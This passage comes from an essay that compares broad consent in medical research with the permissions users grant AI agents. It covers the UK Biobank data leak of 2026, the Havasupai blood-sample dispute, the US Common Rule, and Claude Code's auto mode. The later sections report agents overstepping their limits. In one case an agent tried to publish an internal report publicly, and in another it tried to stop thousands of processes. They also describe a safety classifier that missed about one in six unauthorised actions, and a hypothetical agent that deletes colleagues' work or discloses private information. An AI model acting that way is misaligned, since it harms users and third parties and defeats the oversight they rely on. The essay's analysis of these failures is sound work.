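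The charity has a fair case about what the forms permitted. But the dispute illustrates O'Neill's point that people consent to an action under a description. A volunteer may accept "health-related research by a company" and refuse "research that helps insurers predict who will fall ill", although the same project can fit both descriptions. If it is unclear which description people had in mind, Dougherty's principle of due diligence implies that UK Biobank should find out, and it now has a panel of participants it could ask.

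After the story, 31 people withdrew. Another 166 withdrew after press reports about researchers in China using the data, which the rules also allowed. The Access Committee can apply its criteria correctly and still approve uses that some volunteers would never have chosen. Consenting to a committee's decisions carries this risk. Sheehan's argument does not remove the risk, and shows at most that the volunteers accepted it, provided somebody had explained it to them.

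### Researchers who posted data by mistake

Scientific journals often require researchers to publish the code behind their results. Some UK Biobank researchers posted participants' data along with their code, mostly on GitHub, a website for sharing software. Anyone could then copy the files. The Guardian reported this on 14 March 2026, and UK Biobank responded that the researchers had acted unintentionally and that the data were de-identified.

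De-identified data still contain one record per person. UK Biobank removes names, addresses, exact dates of birth and health service numbers, and withholds unusual details such as rare occupations. It knows of no case in which someone identified a participant without that participant's help. It accepts that a determined person could identify a participant by combining the records with other information, and it has called for new research into the risk, partly because AI models are improving.

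By then, the privacy campaign group medConfidential had noticed a more basic weakness. In *Annex 4 UK Biobank* (2026), written in March, it complained that the charity's research platform seemed to have no check on what researchers took out of it, and that nobody independent had assessed the platform. The charity's own review later confirmed that the check was missing.

### How the data came to be for sale

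The Research Analysis Platform is an online workspace where researchers can study the data without taking a copy. UK Biobank opened it to all researchers in 2021 and made it compulsory in 2024, with a few exceptions. The platform blocked downloads of the files UK Biobank supplied, but it let researchers download files they had made themselves because they needed their results in order to publish. Nothing checked whether a file of "results" was actually a table of individual participants' data. UK Biobank relied on its rules, a training course, and monitoring that could raise an alert only after a download.

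On 14 April 2026 an anonymous researcher emailed UK Biobank to say that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a marketplace owned by the Chinese company Alibaba. Staff found more than 160 listings that mentioned UK Biobank. Most offered either help with analysis or statistics that were already public, but three appeared to offer records of individual participants. One seller advertised records on all 500,000 participants. UK Biobank's own detection systems had missed every listing.

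Staff traced the first listing to a project at the Second Xiangya Hospital. The project's lead researcher said a postgraduate who was not registered on it had used a colleague's login, exported the data and offered them for sale. The lead researcher at Tongji Hospital said a temporary employee there had done much the same through another registered account. The remaining case is still unclear. A screenshot in the listing matched a project at Beijing Chao-Yang Hospital, but the dataset the hospital obtained from the seller matched a different project in Shanghai.

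In April, Ian Murray, the technology minister, told Parliament that three institutions had downloaded the data legitimately, AP reported. The later findings are worse for the system of oversight. In two of the three cases, UK Biobank had vetted an institution, a project and a named researcher, but someone who had never passed any of the charity's checks took the data. These accounts come from the institutions themselves, though, and UK Biobank admits that it has had little chance to verify them.

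The charity believes nobody bought the data. Murray would not guarantee that nobody could identify a participant, because the records could include sex, age, month and year of birth, and measurements from samples.

### The response

Alibaba removed the listings, and UK Biobank banned the institutions it had linked to them. It notified the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, on 17 April. At the government's request, it also closed the platform to every researcher on 23 April, the day Murray spoke in Parliament. On 29 April the regulator's criminal investigators made a separate enquiry into whether someone outside the charity had committed an offence.

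Participants found out more slowly because the charity had agreed with the government not to announce anything before the minister's statement, and could not then email everyone at once. It sent emails from 28 April to 1 May and letters from 1 to 7 May, so many people first heard of the incident in the news. The charity found that this angered participants more than anything else, and that their tone improved once it had written to them. One would expect this reaction from people who regard consent as a relationship.

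In June UK Biobank's Oversight Committee made nine recommendations. According to UK Biobank, the committee consisted of three trustees and two outside members of the charity's information governance committee, with help from an independent security expert. One of the trustees chairs the Access Committee, whose procedures the Oversight Committee had to examine. BioNews' *UK Biobank accepts data security recommendations* calls the Oversight Committee independent, which somewhat overstates its separation from the charity. Even so, the committee's report openly acknowledges several failures and includes an apology for UK Biobank's slowness in policing researchers.

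One recommendation is to recover the data that researchers downloaded in earlier years. *UK Biobank seeks to recall downloads after health data breach* (Moran, 2026) reported that the charity will seek assurances that researchers have deleted the data from their own servers. About 1,200 unfinished projects still legitimately held such data in April, and the last of these will end by April 2027. The contracts allow the charity to audit deletions, and the committee wants it to do so where the risk is greatest, but an audit cannot cover copies that have already left an institution.

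medConfidential (2026) claims that the detailed data have in fact all leaked, and that the June report hides this from participants. This goes well beyond anything UK Biobank has confirmed. The charity is in a weak position to refute it, however, because its platform logs reach back only to mid-2024 and may be incomplete.

In April the charity told researchers to expect access to the platform again in early May. Collins (2026), in *UKB-RAP*, a notice from the charity's chief executive, then announced a gradual reopening from September, at first without downloads. Staff will later check files by hand before researchers can download them, and an automated check should follow in early 2027. Only institutions that have met their duties on training, reporting and deletion will regain access. SC Media's *UK Biobank prepares to reopen research platform following major data breach* reports that some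 researchers remain barred because they have not removed participants' data from their private code repositories.

The platform had not reopened by the end of September. On 22 October Collins said an independent security firm had confirmed that the platform met its security requirements. UK Biobank was then waiting for approval from the government and the bodies that supply health records, according to Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026), a Chinese news report from mid-November.

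### Does the consent survive the failure?

Murray (2026), in *2026 Statement on UK Biobank Data*, told Parliament that participants had explicitly consented to sharing their data with researchers around the world, and that the listings of the data on a shopping site abused their trust. Both statements can be true, because consent to health research doesn't include consent to such a sale. The sellers acted outside the scope of the consent and wronged the participants, but they didn't cancel the permission that the participants had given to others.

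The charity's part in the failure is harder to separate from the consent. Volunteers who consent to a system of oversight give up certain claims on the understanding that the system exists and roughly works. A single theft doesn't show that the system was missing or broken. But if the people in charge know of a serious gap and leave it open, research that continues in the meantime relies on safeguards that volunteers believe they have but don't.

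There is some evidence of this. In 2025 UK Biobank, NHS England and the government agreed that records from family doctors would not go onto the platform until it had a check on outgoing files. So a year before the listings appeared, all three knew that the platform lacked this check and thought it necessary for one kind of health data, but the participants' other data stayed on the platform.

UK Biobank can say in its defence that such checks were hard to introduce. It estimates that checking files by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff, and it was already buying an automated system. Secure platforms of this kind did not exist when it first released data in 2012. Closing the platform would also have held back medical research, which volunteers had joined mainly to help. These are good reasons for accepting some risk for a time, but they don't explain why the charity could not tell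 participants about it. Sending them a letter about the missing check would have cost far less than employing the staff to do it.

The consent most plausibly survives for research that approved scientists did within the rules, even while the gap was open, because the volunteers wanted and permitted that research. The charity's authority to keep supplying data through a platform it knew to be leaky is more doubtful. It could renew that authority only by telling the volunteers and letting them choose, which it did not do until after the data had appeared for sale.

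UK Biobank wrote to participants partly so that they could make an informed decision about staying. By 22 May, 276 had asked to withdraw and 158 of them had confirmed, which is about one in 2,700 of the participants the charity could contact. Most of the 158 chose full withdrawal. The charity describes the numbers as low, and they suggest that few people were angry enough to leave, but they are weaker evidence that the rest renewed their consent. Leaving takes effort and cannot bring back a stolen copy of the data, so a participant might stay without approving. About 9,000 people have no valid contact details and may not know about the incident, and participants who have died cannot reconsider.

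The missing plan that Hofmann describes would have helped here. UK Biobank had a crisis playbook, but it had no way to tell all participants on the same day, and its board heard about the incident a week after the first email. With such a plan, the charity could have given volunteers a much better answer in 2007 about what would happen after a breach than it could give in April 2026.

If broad consent is consent to a reviewer, then a user in bypass mode has no reviewer to consent to. Auto mode has one, but Anthropic builds it, writes its default rules and sells the agent whose actions it reviews. An in-house reviewer can be acceptable, since UK Biobank's Access Committee also belongs to an organisation that wants researchers to use its data. But the bodies that supply UK Biobank's health records can keep its platform closed until they are satisfied, whereas the outside testers of auto mode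 work at Anthropic's invitation and cannot withdraw the product if they find a fault. Users can at least turn auto mode off or add their own deny rules, which gives them finer control than any volunteer has over UK Biobank, provided they know that the reviewer is there and how often it is wrong.

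## The Havasupai blood samples and uses the donors did not expect

The people who offered UK Biobank's data for sale plainly broke its rules, but consent is harder to judge when researchers collect samples openly and later use them in ways the donors say they never agreed to. The Havasupai, a tribe of about 650 people at the bottom of the Grand Canyon, made this complaint against Arizona State University. More than 200 of them gave blood in the early 1990s after researchers told them about a diabetes study, though some signed a form with much broader wording.

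### What the donors heard and what they signed

In 1989 a member of the Havasupai tribe asked John Martin, an anthropologist at the university, to look into diabetes, which affected nearly half of the tribe. Martin, who had worked with the Havasupai since 1963, brought in the geneticist Therese Markow. Drabiak-Syed (2010), in *Lessons from Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona State University Board of Regents*, reports that Markow also wanted to study schizophrenia, and that Martin told her the tribe would not be interested. The project they proposed had three parts, all about diabetes: nutrition classes, blood tests to find people with the disease or at risk of it, and a search for genes linked to it. Martin described it to the Tribal Council as a diabetes project. According to Flores, Hanlon, Lawrence and colleagues (2008), in the *Plaintiffs-Appellants' Opening Brief*, many people were reluctant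 to give blood at first and agreed because they trusted the researchers.

Kevin Zuerlein collected the first samples and obtained over 100 signed forms, which gave the purpose as "to study the causes of behavioral/medical disorders". Zuerlein recalled telling donors that the project would study diabetes, but also naming schizophrenia and depression as examples of complicated diseases. Markow later declared that donors had heard a script with the same examples (Rusing, Hardy, Goddard and colleagues, 2008, *Joint Answering Brief* for the defence).

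Daniel Benyshek took over in 1991. People hesitated to sign, so he asked only for spoken consent. He told them the research was only about diabetes. Markow maintains that he collected forms and that they went missing when she changed universities, but Benyshek says he collected none.

These two methods may explain why accounts differ on the number of donors. Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better* gives roughly 100, close to the number of signed forms. In a 1997 letter, Martin counted 217 samples, and the Arizona Court of Appeals' *Havasupai Tribe v. Arizona Board of Regents* (2008) also gives more than 200.

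### What researchers did with the blood

The search for diabetes genes ended quickly, with Markow reporting in November 1991 that the donors' genes varied too little to explain who had the disease. But the university kept the samples, and researchers there and elsewhere continued to use them. According to the Arizona Court of Appeals, the samples led to at least four doctoral dissertations and various papers, some of them on schizophrenia, inbreeding and ancient migrations from Asia to North America. The migration theories contradict the Havasupai belief that their people originated in the Grand Canyon. Drabiak-Syed counts 23 publications, 15 of them unrelated to diabetes, but Voice Media Group's *Indian Givers* attributes those figures to the lawsuit.

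Accounts differ on how much schizophrenia research took place. The appeals court took most of its facts from an investigator's report and, at that stage of the case, had to read them in the tribe's favour. The science writer Ricki Lewis has argued that the wrongs the tribe alleged never happened. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Havasupai, HeLa, and the Fallacy of Neutral Science* replies that she does not appear to have quoted any member of the tribe.

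Martin's 1997 letter to the Tribal Council supports a position between the two. He wrote that schizophrenia funding had paid for blood sampling for the diabetes work and for a study of dopamine receptor genes, which may play a part in schizophrenia. He explained that Markow had only measured how much these genes varied, because the Havasupai did not want more behavioural research. The researchers therefore seem to have done some work with schizophrenia in mind, though perhaps less than the lawsuit implied. They also knew by then that the tribe did not welcome it.

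Martin believed the project was over until 2002, when he learned that other genetic research had continued. Early the next year he invited Carletta Tilousi, a member of the tribe who was studying at the university, to hear a doctoral student present a dissertation on migration. She asked the student whether he had the tribe's permission. By Drabiak-Syed's account, he admitted that he had not obtained consent and had thought Markow had everything in order. In May 2003 the tribe banished the university's staff from its reservation.

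### A settlement without a ruling

Tilousi and 51 other members sued the university's governing board and several researchers in February 2004, and the tribe filed its own suit in March. A federal judge dismissed the individuals' informed-consent claim in 2005. The judge reasoned that the donors had known a needle would draw their blood, and that even fraud about the purpose would not cancel their consent to that contact. Drabiak-Syed objects that the contact "necessarily implicated the entire project". She is right about the ethics, whether or not she is right about tort law, because people who agree to have their blood drawn have not thereby agreed to every use of it.

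Claims of negligence and emotional distress survived and returned to the state courts, where the dispute was over procedure. Arizona requires people who sue a public body to name a sum they would settle for and give facts to support it, and the trial court found the facts inadequate. The appeals court reversed that decision in November 2008 by two votes to one. Judge Johnsen's majority opinion cited a Colorado case in which a student who gave blood for a rubella test was allowed to sue his school for also testing it for HIV. But the majority said it was not citing such cases as proof of the tribe's claims. The defendants exhausted their appeals on this point in April 2009.

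The university settled a year later. Mello and Wolf (2010), in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case*, report a payment of $700,000 to 41 tribe members and date the agreement to 20 April 2010, though Drabiak-Syed cites a settlement document dated 6 March. The university also had to return the blood, stop studying it and list everyone it had sent samples to. Turtle Talk's *NYTs Article on Havasupai Settlement* (2010) reports that 151 samples remained and that the university had already spent $1.7 million on its defence.

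The lawsuit ended in a settlement, so no court decided whether the consent form covered the later studies. The payment doesn't show what a court would have decided, because a defendant may pay to avoid a more expensive trial or bad publicity. The donors had already lost the claim that raised informed consent most directly.

### The wording and the understanding

Markow argued that the form left researchers free to study any disease or behavioural problem among the Havasupai. Stanford Law School also thinks the wording would permit the additional studies. A good practical reason to rely on wording is that researchers who join later can read a form but have no way to recover what was said in conversation. The doctoral student whom Tilousi questioned was in that position.

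But the wording covers less than this argument requires. Schizophrenia is clearly a behavioural or medical disorder, and inbreeding can affect health, but the route people took to North America is not a disorder. According to the form, the research would also take place at Arizona State and all information would stay private. Markow nevertheless sent samples to other universities and a commercial laboratory, some with details that identified the donors. Anyone who relies on the form's broad purpose must also accept its limits. And if Benyshek's donors never saw a form, its wording cannot define what they agreed to.

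The other reading defines the scope of consent by what the researchers said and what the donors understood. Stanford Law School describes the form as evidence of the agreement rather than the agreement itself, and its *DNA Returned To Tribe, Raising Questions About Consent* quotes Greely as saying that "consent is not a form, it's a process". On this reading, most of the later research was out of scope, because the tribe had asked for help with diabetes, the council heard about diabetes, and Benyshek told donors that nothing else was involved.

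This reading need not depend on the donors' private thoughts. Dougherty's principle of due diligence concerns the evidence available to the recipient. Markow had Martin's warning about schizophrenia before anyone gave blood, and she could have asked the donors. Bommersbach, in *havasupai blood samples*, describes a donor who says she would never have given blood if she had known. Her complaint is serious, but later testimony is weaker evidence because people can regret a use that they did permit.

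Different donors heard different things. Someone who heard Zuerlein mention schizophrenia may have permitted research on it, while someone who spoke only to Benyshek did not, and both samples went to the same university. The researchers caused this difficulty for themselves and could have avoided it by recording what they told each donor.

The second reading is more convincing, since a vague consent form normally takes its meaning from the explanation that comes with it. The choice of reading matters most for the schizophrenia research. The migration studies fall outside the consent on either reading.

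In a 2015 US survey, Tomlinson, De Vries and colleagues measured people's willingness to donate under blanket consent, then measured it again after people had read about concrete uses they might find objectionable. Someone who agrees the first time and refuses the second may have pictured ordinary medical research when they read the broad wording, as the Havasupai pictured diabetes research, so the two answers need not be inconsistent. However, describing an objectionable use also draws attention to it, so a refusal in a survey may overstate how much that use would matter to someone deciding whether to donate.

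Some bioethicists would avoid the question of scope. Caplan and Moreno, in *Havasu 'Baaja informed consent*, suggest asking people to make a gift to science. A gift would free researchers from interpreting old forms, but donors would need to know that they were giving up control, and the Havasupai donors had no reason to think they were. A Canadian geneticist has proposed that people lend their DNA for a particular study and take it back afterwards. A loan would have suited the Havasupai better, because researchers would have returned the samples once the search for diabetes genes had failed.

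### Harm to people who never gave blood

About two-thirds of the tribe gave no blood, but some of the research was about them too. Markow's 1991 grant application stated that schizophrenia affected 7% of the Havasupai, compared with 1% of other populations. A pharmacist who oversaw medical services in the village knew of no study that could have produced this figure. People who believe such a claim may treat any member of the tribe differently, donor or not.

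Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Wheels of Justice Grind Slowly for Havasupai Tribe* (2009) reports that the Havasupai regarded the research on schizophrenia and inbreeding as stigmatizing. The migration studies also challenged the tribe's shared account of its origins. Even if every donor had read and approved every study, members who had not donated would have had no say. The federal court dismissed the claims that the tribe brought on behalf of members who were not plaintiffs.

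It doesn't follow that every affected person must consent. Researchers regularly publish unwelcome findings about groups, and if each member had a veto there would be little social science or history. People have an interest in what others say about their group, but that interest doesn't always give them a claim they can waive or enforce. The Havasupai had a stronger case than most groups because the researchers had obtained the Tribal Council's cooperation for a project on diabetes. The council could speak for non-donors in a way that individual donors could not, and the researchers went beyond what they had told the council.

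An agent's user, like a single donor, can waive only their own claims. Suppose a user lets an agent answer email, and it explains a missed deadline by mentioning a colleague's illness. The user has permitted the agent to write, but cannot waive the colleague's claim to confidentiality. The recipient has no general claim against getting an email, but does have a claim not to be deceived. The owner of a shared system may have given the user access only for some purposes, and an agent using the same account has no wider permission.

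A permission prompt would give the user a chance to notice the colleague's interest and remove the sentence. But the disclosure can be permitted only by the person affected or by someone entitled to decide for them, such as an employer who sets rules for a shared server.

People affected by an agent also need to be able to find out what it did. The tribe had to ask the university where its members' blood had gone, and the investigation produced a 152-page report. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* recommends keeping records that let affected people and others reconstruct an agent's actions and see who approved them. But full logs would expose more private information, so the paper also recommends limiting what each person can see. In the email example, the colleague should be able to learn that the agent disclosed the illness, but not read the rest of the user's mail.

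The two readings differ on whether "clean up old branches" covers branches on the server. Going by the wording alone, it does, because the instruction isn't limited to the user's own machine, just as "behavioral/medical disorders" covered schizophrenia. On the other reading, the scope depends on what the user and the agent had been discussing. If they had discussed only clutter on the user's laptop, the server was out of scope. If the conversation left this unclear, the agent should have asked. Neither reading affects a colleague's claim to work stored on the server.

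## The US rule on broad consent and what it makes people disclose

The Havasupai donors and the university argued over one vague phrase on a consent form. The Common Rule, which governs most federally conducted or funded research on people, now lists what a consent form must include when researchers ask people to agree to studies that nobody has designed yet. Maloy and Bass (2020) explain in *Understanding Broad Consent* that researchers previously had to either ask for consent to a particular study or ask an ethics board to waive consent. A revision that took effect in January 2019 added broad consent as a third option.

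The new option covers only the storage and later research use of identifiable information or samples that researchers or doctors have already collected for another purpose. People cannot use it to agree in advance to an unspecified injection or operation. An agent's user permits unlisted actions that can be destructive, so the US disclosure list is better treated as a minimum for agents than as a complete standard.

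### What the form must contain

The Code of Federal Regulations (2019), in section 46.116(d) of title 45, requires the form to describe in general terms the types of research that may follow. The description must give enough information that a reasonable person would expect the consent to permit the types of research conducted. Like Dougherty's principle, this test concerns the available evidence, but it puts the burden on whoever writes the form. The Havasupai form would clearly fail the test for the migration studies, and perhaps for the schizophrenia research.

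Allow rules for agents often have the same weakness. Anthropic reports that by June 2026 about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and many had one for a program such as Python. An experienced programmer may know how much that permits, but most people who saw "python" in a settings file would not expect it to let the agent delete a shared folder.

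The form must also describe the information or samples that researchers might use, whether anyone might share them, and what types of institution or researcher might use them. It must specify how long the institution may store the material and how long researchers may use it, and both periods can be indefinite. The rule doesn't limit time or recipients. It only requires that people be told about them before they agree.

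The most unusual element is a warning for participants who won't receive details of each study. The form must include a statement that they won't receive these details and that they might have refused some of the studies. The warning is uncomfortable to include because people learn from it that they may be agreeing to something they would object to. The UK Biobank volunteers who left because of insurers would have needed to know this.

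In practice, consent forms often don't clearly tell participants that they will not hear about later studies. Anek, Dukaew and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of compliance and language use in broad informed consent forms*, examined 54 forms from international trials with a site at Chiang Mai University in Thailand. They found no adequate statement of this in 35 of them. On average, the statement took up 0.6% of the text, or roughly a dozen words in a form of about 2,200. Some forms mentioned only that nobody would contact the participant again for permission. All the forms came from one faculty's files, and US law did not necessarily apply to every trial, so these figures may not hold for American institutions.

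Several elements carry over from ordinary consent. People must be told about foreseeable risks, expected benefits and how far the institution will keep their records confidential. They must also be told that they can refuse without penalty and stop taking part at any time. Where relevant, the form must include a statement that someone may profit from the samples, or that researchers may sequence a whole genome. Unless the institution will always disclose research results that matter to participants' health, the form must include a statement that they may not receive them. It must also include a contact for questions about their rights or the use of their material, and for reporting harm.

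An ethics board can let researchers drop parts of an ordinary consent form in some low-risk studies, but it can't let them drop or change any element of broad consent. The Code also forbids any consent form from including language that makes people appear to waive their legal rights, or that releases researchers from liability for negligence. Claude Code's bypass mode, by contrast, prompts users to accept responsibility for the agent's unchecked actions. An ethics board might have to remove a similar sentence from a research consent form, depending on its wording.

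An ordinary consent form must open with a short, focused account of the reasons someone might or might not want to take part. The Code exempts broad consent from this requirement, although people seem to need such a summary more when they are agreeing to something abstract.

A larger gap is that the form need not explain who will decide whether a later study goes ahead. Sheehan holds that people can give informed consent to a system of governance, and on that view this is the main thing they should know. The required disclosures also leave out the consequences of withdrawing, which an ordinary form must describe when appropriate. A participant could therefore receive every required disclosure and still not know that withdrawing cannot remove their data from a finished analysis.

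### A limited review and a refusal that lasts

Ethics boards in the United States, called institutional review boards, normally weigh a study's risks against its expected benefits and check that researchers select participants fairly. With broad consent, a limited review can replace much of this. For storage, the Code of Federal Regulations (2020) exempts the board from making its usual findings. According to CITI Program's *Understanding Broad Consent* (2023), a training sheet, the board must still confirm that researchers obtained broad consent and documented it. If the way the material is stored will change for research purposes, the board must also confirm that privacy protections are adequate.

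A later study that uses the material can qualify for a separate exemption, which HHS, the US health department, describes in published answers from its advisory committee. For that exemption, the board checks whether privacy protections are adequate and whether the study falls within the scope of the broad consent, but it does not have to decide whether the study is worth doing.

Auto mode's classifier has a similar task when it decides whether a user's words cover an action. A check on scope protects people only if the original permission has meaningful limits, so a form that covers "any health research" gives the board little to enforce. Judging scope is also difficult, as the classifier's errors in March suggest. A board has an advantage over the classifier because it has more than a few seconds and can compare a written proposal with a written description.

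Under the rule, if a person declines a request for broad consent, no board may later waive consent for storing or studying that person's identifiable material. Otherwise, a researcher who was refused could ask the board for permission to proceed anyway, and the request for consent would be close to a formality.

The protection has two weaknesses. It covers only identifiable material, so researchers can still remove the identifiers and use a sample without the person's agreement. It also gives institutions a reason not to ask for broad consent. Suppose a hospital asks 10,000 patients and 1,000 refuse. It must keep track of those 1,000, and no board can waive consent for their identifiable records. A second hospital that never asks anyone has no refusals to track and can still apply for a waiver covering all 10,000, if the research is low-risk and meets the other conditions.

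Keeping track of refusals is difficult. In *Challenges and questions remain as the one year anniversary of the implementation*, BRANY, a company that provides ethics reviews, asks how far an institution must follow a refusal, and what happens if someone gives conflicting answers at different facilities or changes their mind. Agent products have the same problem on a smaller scale. Claude Code can lose an instruction such as "don't push" in a long conversation, and the instruction then no longer gives any protection.

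### Why few institutions chose it

Regulators first proposed making broad consent the only route to later research on biological samples, including samples without identifiers, as Lynch, Wolf and Barnes (2019) recount in *Implementing Regulatory Broad Consent Under the Revised Common Rule*. Researchers and patients objected that this would hold back medical advances. The final rule mostly kept the older routes and made broad consent optional, and Lynch, Wolf and Barnes predicted that institutions would probably not use it.

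The available evidence suggests they were right. The University of Oregon's *Broad Consent*, a guidance page for researchers, says the university's board does not plan to offer the option. It cites the sophisticated tracking system that broad consent would require, and notes that researchers can instead seek consent for each study, request a waiver or remove identifiers. BRANY likewise concluded that broad consent was not a great option for most institutions. These are the judgments of individual organizations, though, not a national count.

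*Broad-scale informed consent*, a survey of US research institutions, found that progress on open-ended consent varied even within single institutions. Institutions had made slightly more progress on general permission to contact people about research than on permission to use samples or clinical data. A notable number had policies only for the future use of material without identifiers. Because the survey covered open-ended consent in general, it cannot show how many institutions follow the federal list.

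Institutions used broad consent forms long before the revision. As an advisory committee told HHS in 2017, the revision created a new legal route for an already common practice. Low uptake of that route is therefore evidence against its administrative design, but only weak evidence against broad consent itself.

The provision was still part of the rule in April 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Research Subjects (Common Rule)* (2026). Ropes & Gray's *Inching Toward Harmonization* (2024) reports that the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates drug and device trials under its own rules, was still considering whether to adopt it in February 2024. Congress's deadline for bringing the two sets of rules together had passed more than four years earlier. A new body has since replaced the committee that advised on broad consent.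 Its first project, described in JD Supra's *In First Project, NACHRP—Successor to SACHRP*, concerns studies outside federal regulation.

### Where other guidance agrees

The US rule is one of several attempts to define an acceptable form of open-ended consent. In 2013 the bioethicist David Wendler distinguished broad consent from blanket consent on the grounds that broad consent comes with restrictions, either on the kinds of research or on how it is approved. *Stakeholder views on informed consent models for future use of biological samples*, a study in Malawi and South Africa, makes the same distinction and lists independent ethics committee review of future research as one of the conditions of broad consent.

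Bioethicists at a US National Institutes of Health workshop reached a similar position, which Grady and colleagues published in 2015. They proposed broad consent at the start, oversight of later research, and continuing communication with donors where feasible. The US rule provides for the initial consent and some of the oversight, but it lets an institution replace continuing communication with a statement that participants won't hear about particular studies.

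Canada's national research ethics policy also accepts broad consent for stored material and relies on ethics boards to review later research. In the European Union, Recital 33 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) would let people consent to certain areas of research, in keeping with recognised ethical standards, because researchers often cannot fully specify their purposes when they collect data. People could also limit their consent to some areas or parts of projects. A recital guides interpretation of the law but is not itself binding.

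The 2016 revision of the World Medical Association's Declaration of Taipei requires more disclosure than the US list. Under the declaration, consent to indefinite future uses is valid only if people know the rules of access and the governance arrangements, as well as the risks and the purpose of the collection. An ethics committee must also approve the use of the material and check whether the original consent is sufficient.

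All of these accept that people can agree to research without knowing the particular study, and none treats the initial agreement as unlimited. They mostly rely on somebody other than the researcher to apply the limits later. They disagree more about what participants should be told after they sign and how much they can choose which research to agree to. The US rule is among the least demanding about what participants are told later, but it is unusual in requiring a warning that they might have refused some of the studies.

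### Willingness and understanding

If broad consent put people off, institutions would have another reason to avoid it. Sanderson and colleagues (2017) tested whether it does in a survey experiment with patients from 11 US healthcare systems. They randomly assigned each patient to read one of three descriptions of an imaginary biobank. In the first, donors could choose among types of research, and the biobank restricted who could receive their data. The second had the same restrictions on sharing but asked for broad consent, and the third combined broad consent with open sharing.

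The researchers expected more people to join under the restrictive terms, but willingness did not differ between the groups, and 66% overall said they would take part. The survey drew 13,000 responses, but from only 15.8% of the people eligible. Answering a question about an imaginary biobank also takes less commitment than giving blood to a real one. Even so, the random assignment makes the survey good evidence that broad terms alone don't deter many people.

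Other surveys seem to conflict with this result. *Genes, cells, and biobanks*, which argues that biobanks still have a consent problem, cites a nationally representative 2016 US survey in which nearly 44% found blanket consent unacceptable and 38% thought it the worst option. *Understanding the Public's Reservations about Broad Consent and Study-By-Study Consent* (De Vries, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2016) also reports reservations about asking for permission for each study.

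The results may differ because the studies asked different questions. People who compare several policies can see what control they would give up. Each person in Sanderson's experiment saw only one policy and decided whether to join, which is closer to what happens at a clinic or when a program opens in a new default mode. An institution can use their answers to estimate how many people will sign, but not to conclude that people would choose those terms over others.

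It shows even less about understanding. *High Patient Willingness to Grant Broad Consent for Real-World Data Use* describes a rheumatology clinic that gave a broad consent form to 390 outpatients in 2023 and 2024. About 75% returned it signed, and only two of those included in the analysis asked about its content or technical details. The other questions were about which copy to keep. None of the people who refused at the clinic had read the document, so they weren't objecting to its terms.

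Patients may have asked few questions because the form was clear. But two other patients ticked "yes" to every item and returned the form unsigned, which suggests that some people were not paying close attention. The English text of the Chiang Mai forms required, on average, about a tenth-grade reading level, above the sixth- to eighth-grade level that plain-language guidance recommends.

About 86% of Sanderson's respondents would want to know what would happen if a researcher misused their health information. The US list requires a contact for reporting harm but no account of what the institution would then do. Hofmann, a philosopher, demands a plan in case of a breach, and most donors seem to want one too.

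### A notice for auto-approval

Suppose an agent product had to meet each US element before a user switched on auto-approval. For a programming agent with a reviewing model, the notice could read:

> If you turn this on, the agent will act without asking you or telling you about each action first. You might have refused some of these actions.
>
> The agent can edit and delete files, run commands, install software and change shared code on servers that your account can reach. It can read any file that you can open. It sends what it reads to our company, and it may send information to services you have connected and to other agents.
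>
> The agent can finish long tasks without waiting for you. It can also permanently destroy work, including your colleagues' work, or publish something private. A second AI model checks most risky actions. In our test, it missed about one in six of the actions that went beyond what users had authorized.
>
> The agent may not tell you about important things it finds, such as an exposed password.
>
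> We keep session records for [period]. We use them to improve our products only if you agree.
>
> This setting applies to all new sessions until you turn it off. You can refuse it, or turn it off at any time, and still use the agent. Turning it off will not restore anything the agent has deleted.
>
> You can send questions and reports of damage to [name and address].

The US list would not require the sentences about the second model or the limits of turning the setting off. Those sentences fill the list's gaps on oversight and withdrawal. The exposed password corresponds to medical results that a participant may never receive, and the sentence about improving products corresponds to commercial profit. Genome sequencing has no obvious counterpart.

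Anthropic's October announcement about auto mode is much shorter. It says that an automated check will review actions in place of the user, and that "safe actions go ahead, and risky ones are blocked" while Claude looks for another route. This clearly discloses the change in who decides, a disclosure the US rule would not require. The announcement also says that the mode will apply to new sessions by default.

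The description of what the agent may do is weaker. "Safe" and "risky" are the reviewer's conclusions, so a user can't tell from them whether the agent may overwrite a shared branch or email a client. Anthropic's own evidence also shows that the statement that risky actions are blocked is too strong, since auto mode missed some clearly dangerous commands in the August experiment. The announcement has no equivalent of the warning that the user might have refused some actions.

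Anthropic's longer August article supplies some of what is missing. It acknowledges that auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommends that people personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. It also describes actions that the classifier blocked inside the company. In one case, a report failed to upload to an internal drive, and Claude tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. In another, Claude tried to stop processes across about 2,000 groups of running programs. A user who read these examples would have a much better idea of the foreseeable risks, but Anthropic estimates that the article takes 16 minutes to read.

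A user running Claude Code in a terminal can leave auto mode with a keystroke, which fits the GDPR's requirement that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it.

Judging by the clinic's experience, the model notice is still longer than many people will read, so the most important points should come first. A product should not copy the US exemption that lets broad consent forms omit an opening summary. The first two sentences of its notice should tell users that the agent will act without asking and that they might have refused some of what it does.

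## Meta consent and an experiment with standing permission rules

People can only accept or refuse the permission in the model notice as a whole. Some bioethicists want to give people more say, either by asking them again before each new study or by letting them choose beforehand which studies they want to be asked about. Agent products offer a similar choice when they let users mark kinds of action "allow", "ask" or "never". In an experiment from August 2026, people who wrote such rules stopped less overreach than people who approved or denied each action individually.

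### How repeated requests become routine

Under dynamic consent, researchers use an online platform to tell people about each new use of their data and ask for permission. *Dynamic Consent for Secondary Use of Health Data* describes it as a way for patients to stay involved, manage their preferences in real time and withdraw. In the University of Oxford's RUDY study of rare diseases, for example, participants register on a website and can return there to change their choices.

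The ethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm accept that dynamic consent protects people's control over their data. But in *Meta consent* (2015), they point out that only 40% to 90% of people agree to further research on their health data, so a system that needs new consent for every project could lose much of that data. People would also receive so many requests that they might start answering out of habit. Ploug and Holm had already written about this danger in a 2013 article. Even Manson, their main critic, cites that article in *The ethics of biobanking* for the risk that repeated requests leave only a "ritual" of consent.

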